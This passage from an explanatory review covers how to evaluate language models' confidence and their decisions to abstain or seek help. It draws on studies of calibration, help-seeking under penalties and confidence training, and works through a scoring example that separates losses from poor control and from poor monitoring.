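4. Force the model to use that action on some questions.
5. In separate trials, tell the model exactly when to use it.
6. Repeat the test with reworded prompts.
7. Compare the model's score with the best possible policy and with fixed policies, such as never answering.

### Answers and confidence before choices

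If a model is also made to answer every question, researchers can tell whether each abstention avoided an error or threw away a right answer. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on hard tasks. Gemini 3 Flash was right 52.4% of the time when it had to answer everything and 52.5% of the time when it could abstain, so its abstentions removed almost no errors. Yet the ratings it gave before answering helped predict its success, so poor monitoring cannot fully explain this result.

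A model may also change its answer between prompts. Moon compared how many right answers models declined to give with how many a rule based on their own confidence would have declined. The excess ranged from 1% to 15% of abstentions, depending on how the analysis treated changed answers. An evaluation avoids this problem if it shows the model its original answer and asks whether to keep it.

Researchers should measure confidence before the prompt mentions abstention, as Kumaran and colleagues did, because a rating given afterward may partly reflect the decision to abstain. Even a verbal rating given beforehand may reflect commitment to an answer, which is one reason to add a second measure, such as log-probability confidence.

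When a company keeps a model's probabilities private, researchers can ask the model to rate more than its confidence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 12 models rate their effort and ability, among other things, as well as their confidence. On average, the best of these ratings had an AUROC 0.07 to 0.10 higher than confidence, though picking the best one after seeing the results exaggerates the gain.

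### Varying the stakes and forcing help

You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, let seven open models answer multiple-choice questions themselves or consult an expert with a stated accuracy. A right answer earned one point from either source and a wrong one earned nothing, but consulting cost points. A model should therefore consult when

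confidence < expert accuracy − cost of consulting

If the expert is right 80% of the time and asking deducts 0.1 points, the model should ask whenever its confidence is below 70%. The researchers measured the model's confidence in a separate prompt that did not mention the expert, then tried 54 combinations of expert accuracy and penalty for asking.

All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident, but they responded badly to the penalty for waiting. Introducing a 0.1-point penalty should have reduced requests by 10 to 16 percentage points, yet in four models it increased them by 12 to 14. With a 1.5-point penalty, asking the expert scored −0.5 at best, while even a wrong answer of the model's own scored 0, yet the models still asked on 21% to 94% of questions.

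No level of confidence could justify asking for help with that penalty for waiting, so the result does not depend on how researchers measure confidence. In a wider comparison of 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, 16 asked for help more than half the time under the same penalty.

Moon used another check that needs no confidence measure. A model with fixed confidence should never decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. The small models in the main experiment did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did it on 40%.

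Forcing help on randomly chosen questions, as Boldt and colleagues did with reminders, shows whether the help works. *Nudgeability* (2026) tests whether a prompt that increases delegation to tools does so on problems the model fails unaided and not on those it solves. But a tool may fail on the same problems as the model, in which case there is no reason to use it. Abstention needs no forced trials because the scoring rule already sets the value of abstaining.

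### Instructions and wording

A model may register that an answer is doubtful and still not work out what to do about it. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six leading 2024 models on GPQA questions, where a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Refusing was always the best choice, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers posed the same choice as a gamble, with no science question attached, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. The models could apply the rule, but they usually didn't when they also had a question to answer.

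The models tested by You et al. were less capable. They could pick the larger of two numbers almost perfectly. But when a prompt gave them their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost of consulting the expert, they chose the better action only 59% to 69% of the time, and always choosing the same action would have scored 50%. Stating the expected score of each action raised their rate of better choices to between 83% and almost 100%. Difficulty with the calculation may therefore explain some of their poor decisions about whether to consult the expert.

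Instructions can also make a model's answers less accurate. When You et al. added a table of expected scores to science questions, the accuracy of three models' own answers fell by 6 to 36 percentage points in one version of the test. Researchers who add instructions need to measure accuracy again.

Rewording the prompt shows how much a result depends on the wording. With the threshold at 75%, two paraphrases of Moon's rule produced average abstention rates of 35% and 10%. If raising the stakes changes abstention by less than those 25 percentage points, results from a single prompt are weak evidence that the model responds to stakes.

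Researchers should also decide in advance what counts as an abstention, because a model can decline to answer without using the expected words. For one model, Moon counted 20% of replies as abstentions when a grader judged the whole reply, but only 1% when a program looked for set phrases in the first sentence.

### Splitting the lost points

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and an abstention scores nothing, so a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. Model A answers all 100 questions. It is 95% confident in 40 answers, of which 38 are right, and 50% confident in the other 60, of which 30 are right.

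| Policy | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything, as Model A did | 68 | 32 | −220 |
| Obey Model A's own confidence | 38 | 2 | 20 |
| Answer only the questions it gets right | 68 | 0 | 68 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss through control is the difference between obeying its confidence and what it did:

20 − (−220) = 240 points

The loss through monitoring is the difference between perfect monitoring and obeying its actual confidence:

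68 − 20 = 48 points

Nobody can foresee every error, so 48 points is the most that better monitoring could add without better answers.

Now suppose Model B also answers every question, with the same answers as Model A, but is 95% confident each time. It also scores −220. Acting on its confidence would change nothing, so it loses no points through control and all 288 through monitoring. Although the two models have the same overall score, an external rule that enforced the 90% threshold would gain Model A 240 points and Model B none.

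Never answering would recover 220 of the 240 points that Model A loses through control, without using confidence at all. Most of the loss therefore comes from a threshold for answering that is far too low, and only the last 20 points require choosing which questions to answer.

To see how well a model chooses which questions to answer, researchers need to compare policies that answer the same number of questions. If Model A answered 40 questions at random, it would score −88 on average, so choosing 40 by confidence adds 108 points. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how comparing models that answer different numbers of questions can mislead. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. These figures don't show which model abstains better,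 because the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only its most confident 5%.

The split depends on the stakes. If the penalty for a wrong answer were one point instead of nine, Model A would score 36 whether it answered everything or acted on its confidence, so the score would not reveal its poor control. The loss through control can also be negative. Model B would score 220 points more by abstaining from everything than by acting on its confidence, because abstaining would make up for its poor monitoring.

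Moon's results allow a rough split between points lost through control and points lost through monitoring. In one condition, a right answer earned one point and an abstention half a point, and models were prompted to reply with an answer or "I abstain". They scored 0.025 points per question more than they would have by always abstaining. Applying an external threshold to their confidence would have raised that gain to 0.092 points, and perfect selection of which questions to answer would have raised it to 0.237. The models therefore lost about 0.07 points through control and 0.14 through monitoring. The split is rough because the threshold used confidence that Moon had corrected with the right answers to other questions in the same set, not the models' own ratings.

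*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also found that poor monitoring was the main problem. Models were offered nine coding contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. They earned a dollar if they accepted and succeeded, and lost a dollar if they accepted and failed. Each model could complete about half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all. The models' decisions were broadly consistent with their stated chances of success, but those chances were too high. This consistency does not show that the models used the threshold that would earn the most, because Barkan and colleagues inferred each model's attitude to risk from the same decisions.

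One model in that study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned more with experience because it accepted fewer contracts. Its confidence became no better at separating tasks it could do from tasks it couldn't, so a rising score doesn't necessarily mean that self-knowledge is improving.

Fixed policies also reveal when a test rewards caution too heavily. A model that refuses everything would get full marks on an evaluation that counts only correct refusals. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) avoids this by scoring AI agents both on the feasible tasks they complete and on whether they stop when something makes a task impossible.

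### Own ability or shared difficulty?

Splitting the losses assumes that a model's confidence is an estimate of its own success. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (May 2026) tested whether confidence instead reflects how hard a question is for language models in general. They asked 20 models to say yes or no to whether they could solve each problem in six sets, which ranged from general knowledge to law, mathematics and programming, and then compared the models in pairs. If confidence reflects a model's own ability, then when two models give different answers about a problem, the one that says yes should be more likely to solve it.

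Differences in confidence barely tracked differences in success. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was only 0.04 for general knowledge and 0.03 for olympiad mathematics, and even these small correlations disappeared among models with similar overall accuracy. The correlation was higher, at 0.07, for an easier set of mathematics problems, but Moran and Whiting found that some models were solving those problems in their written reasoning before saying whether they could solve them.

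In six of seven comparisons, the average judgement of all the models also predicted a model's success better than that model's own judgement did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.75 for the average and 0.62 for its own judgement. This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because averaging cancels out errors peculiar to each model. The average could therefore predict better even if every model knew something about its own abilities.

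With yes-or-no answers, the comparison also treats a model that is 55% confident the same as one that is 95% confident if both say yes. Moran and Whiting's main test also concerned predictions made before an attempt, so it does not show that a model's confidence in a finished answer lacks information about that particular model.

Confidence that reflects only how hard a question is for models in general can still help a model decide when to abstain, since a model tends to fail on questions that most models get wrong. It is a poor guide to delegation, because a teammate is likely to fail on the same questions. A test of delegation should therefore include questions that only one of the two models answers correctly, and check whether the model's confidence predicts its own success better than the teammate's confidence does.

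Moon trained models to abstain, using labels based on either the model's own confidence or another model's. OLMo 3 7B did no better with its own labels than with the other model's, which suggests that it had learned which questions are hard. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with its own labels, but Moon ran that test only once, on 500 questions.

### Two signals in trained confidence

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (September 2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the right option. Before training, the models' verbal estimates barely correlated with the true figure (0.04). After training, a probe reading the models' activations reached 0.73 on topics left out of the training.

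The researchers then compared this trained confidence with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probability is on one option, whether or not that option is right:

output consistency = 1 − entropy of the answer probabilities ÷ log(number of options)

Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has a consistency of about 0.88, but only a 1% chance of being right.

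On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the order reversed (0.84 for consistency and 0.99 for accuracy). When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence switched to tracking consistency. The further an individual question was from the training examples, the more closely confidence tracked consistency relative to accuracy.

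Confidence that tracks consistency misses errors that a model makes reliably. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors itself, since it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Evaluations should therefore include unfamiliar topics and questions that the model repeatedly gets wrong in the same way. If the model's confidence stays high on those questions, that confidence probably tracks the consistency of its answers.

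The study covered only small models answering without written reasoning. The training also left the altered copies unable to answer questions, so the study cannot show whether a model would act on confidence learned this way.

### Does confidence training transfer?

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025, *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on two confidence tasks. In one, the model rated its confidence in a single answer. In the other, it saw two questions and chose the one it was more likely to get right. To set the training targets, the researchers asked the model each question several times and measured how often its answers agreed. For the rating task, they then converted this agreement into the accuracy typical of answers with that level of agreement.

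The table shows how well GPT-4.1-mini's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones in three areas that were not part of the training.

| AUROC of single-answer ratings | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

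Training on ratings transferred to new subjects, but with smaller gains than in the training subjects. Training on comparisons did not improve ratings, and training on ratings did not reliably improve comparisons. Training on both tasks helped GPT-4.1-mini with both, but it left Llama slightly worse at comparisons than training on comparisons alone did.

A good result on one confidence task is therefore weak evidence about another, which is a further reason to measure confidence in two ways. Steyvers and colleagues trained and tested only confidence judgements, so their results don't show whether a model with better ratings would also abstain more sensibly.

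### What a calibration score leaves out

Model A is perfectly calibrated but scores −220 because its actions don't depend on its confidence. A calibration score alone therefore cannot establish that a model acts on the confidence it reports.

A good calibration score also doesn't establish that the model can pick out its errors. The quiz player Omar was perfectly calibrated but could not pick out his. Calibration and discrimination can move in opposite directions. On common misconceptions, training on ratings improved GPT-4.1-mini's discrimination (AUROC) but raised its calibration error from 0.10 to 0.18.

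Good calibration on one set of tasks may not carry over to harder ones. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models estimate their chance of completing computer tasks before starting. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their estimates, but their success rates fell by more. The least overconfident model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 38 and 41.

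Finally, calibration does not measure how much harm errors do or whether help is available. Two wrong answers in 40 may be acceptable in a quiz but not when prescribing drugs. Deciding whether a model is safe to use requires testing its behaviour on the relevant tasks, with the same stakes and the help it will actually have.

### From results to conclusions and remedies

| Result | Conclusion it supports | Possible remedy |
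|---|---|---|
| Decisions follow confidence, but neither confidence measure separates right answers from wrong ones | Monitoring is poor on these questions | Confidence training, or comparing several answers to the same question |
| Confidence separates right from wrong, and the model can apply the rule when told, but its decisions ignore confidence | Control is poor under these prompts | An external threshold, or separate prompts for the answer, confidence and decision |
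| Decisions follow confidence, but abstention barely changes with the stakes | There is coupling, but the threshold does not adjust | An external threshold set for the stakes |
| The model chooses badly even when told its chance of being right and the threshold | It does not apply the rule, whatever it knows about its answers | Making the decision outside the model |
| Forced help does not improve results | Declining help is not a fault | More useful help |
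| Rewording reverses the result | The finding applies only to particular prompts | Testing the wording that people will use |
| The model scores no better than a fixed policy | Its confidence in individual answers is bringing no measurable benefit | The fixed policy, until something else beats it |

In Wu and colleagues' study, when the penalty on GPQA was eight times the reward, asking for the answer, the confidence and the decision in separate prompts raised the average score from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same steps in one prompt hardly helped. Even with separate prompts, the average was below the 0 that a fixed policy of never answering would have scored.

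A confidence threshold applied outside the model is an external compensation, so good results show that the combined system works, not that the model has learned to control when it answers. Zhang and colleagues trained models only to answer accurately, then used a separate confidence measure to withhold doubtful answers. When compared at the same number of answers, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than three methods that train models to abstain. The threshold also remained adjustable, whereas a model trained to abstain tends to settle at one abstention rate.

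You et al. also gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question by letting an external rule choose between a model's answer and the expert's. But a simpler rule that used only the model's average accuracy gained just as much, so confidence in individual answers added nothing.

The right answers used to set an external threshold should also come from the kind of questions the system will face. Moon set a threshold using questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge collection, and applied it to PopQA, which asks about both well-known and obscure things. At a threshold of 75%, it did worse than never answering.

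Training a model's decisions directly can improve its score without making its choices more coherent. In a study by You and colleagues, training reduced the points that models lost through poor decisions by 59% to 87% on new questions. Yet the trained models were more likely to change their choices when accuracy and cost changed but the expected score of consulting stayed the same.

Moon trained OLMo 3 to abstain according to a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, the model answered only 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that share to at least 93%. A trained model therefore needs testing with reworded prompts as much as an untrained one does.
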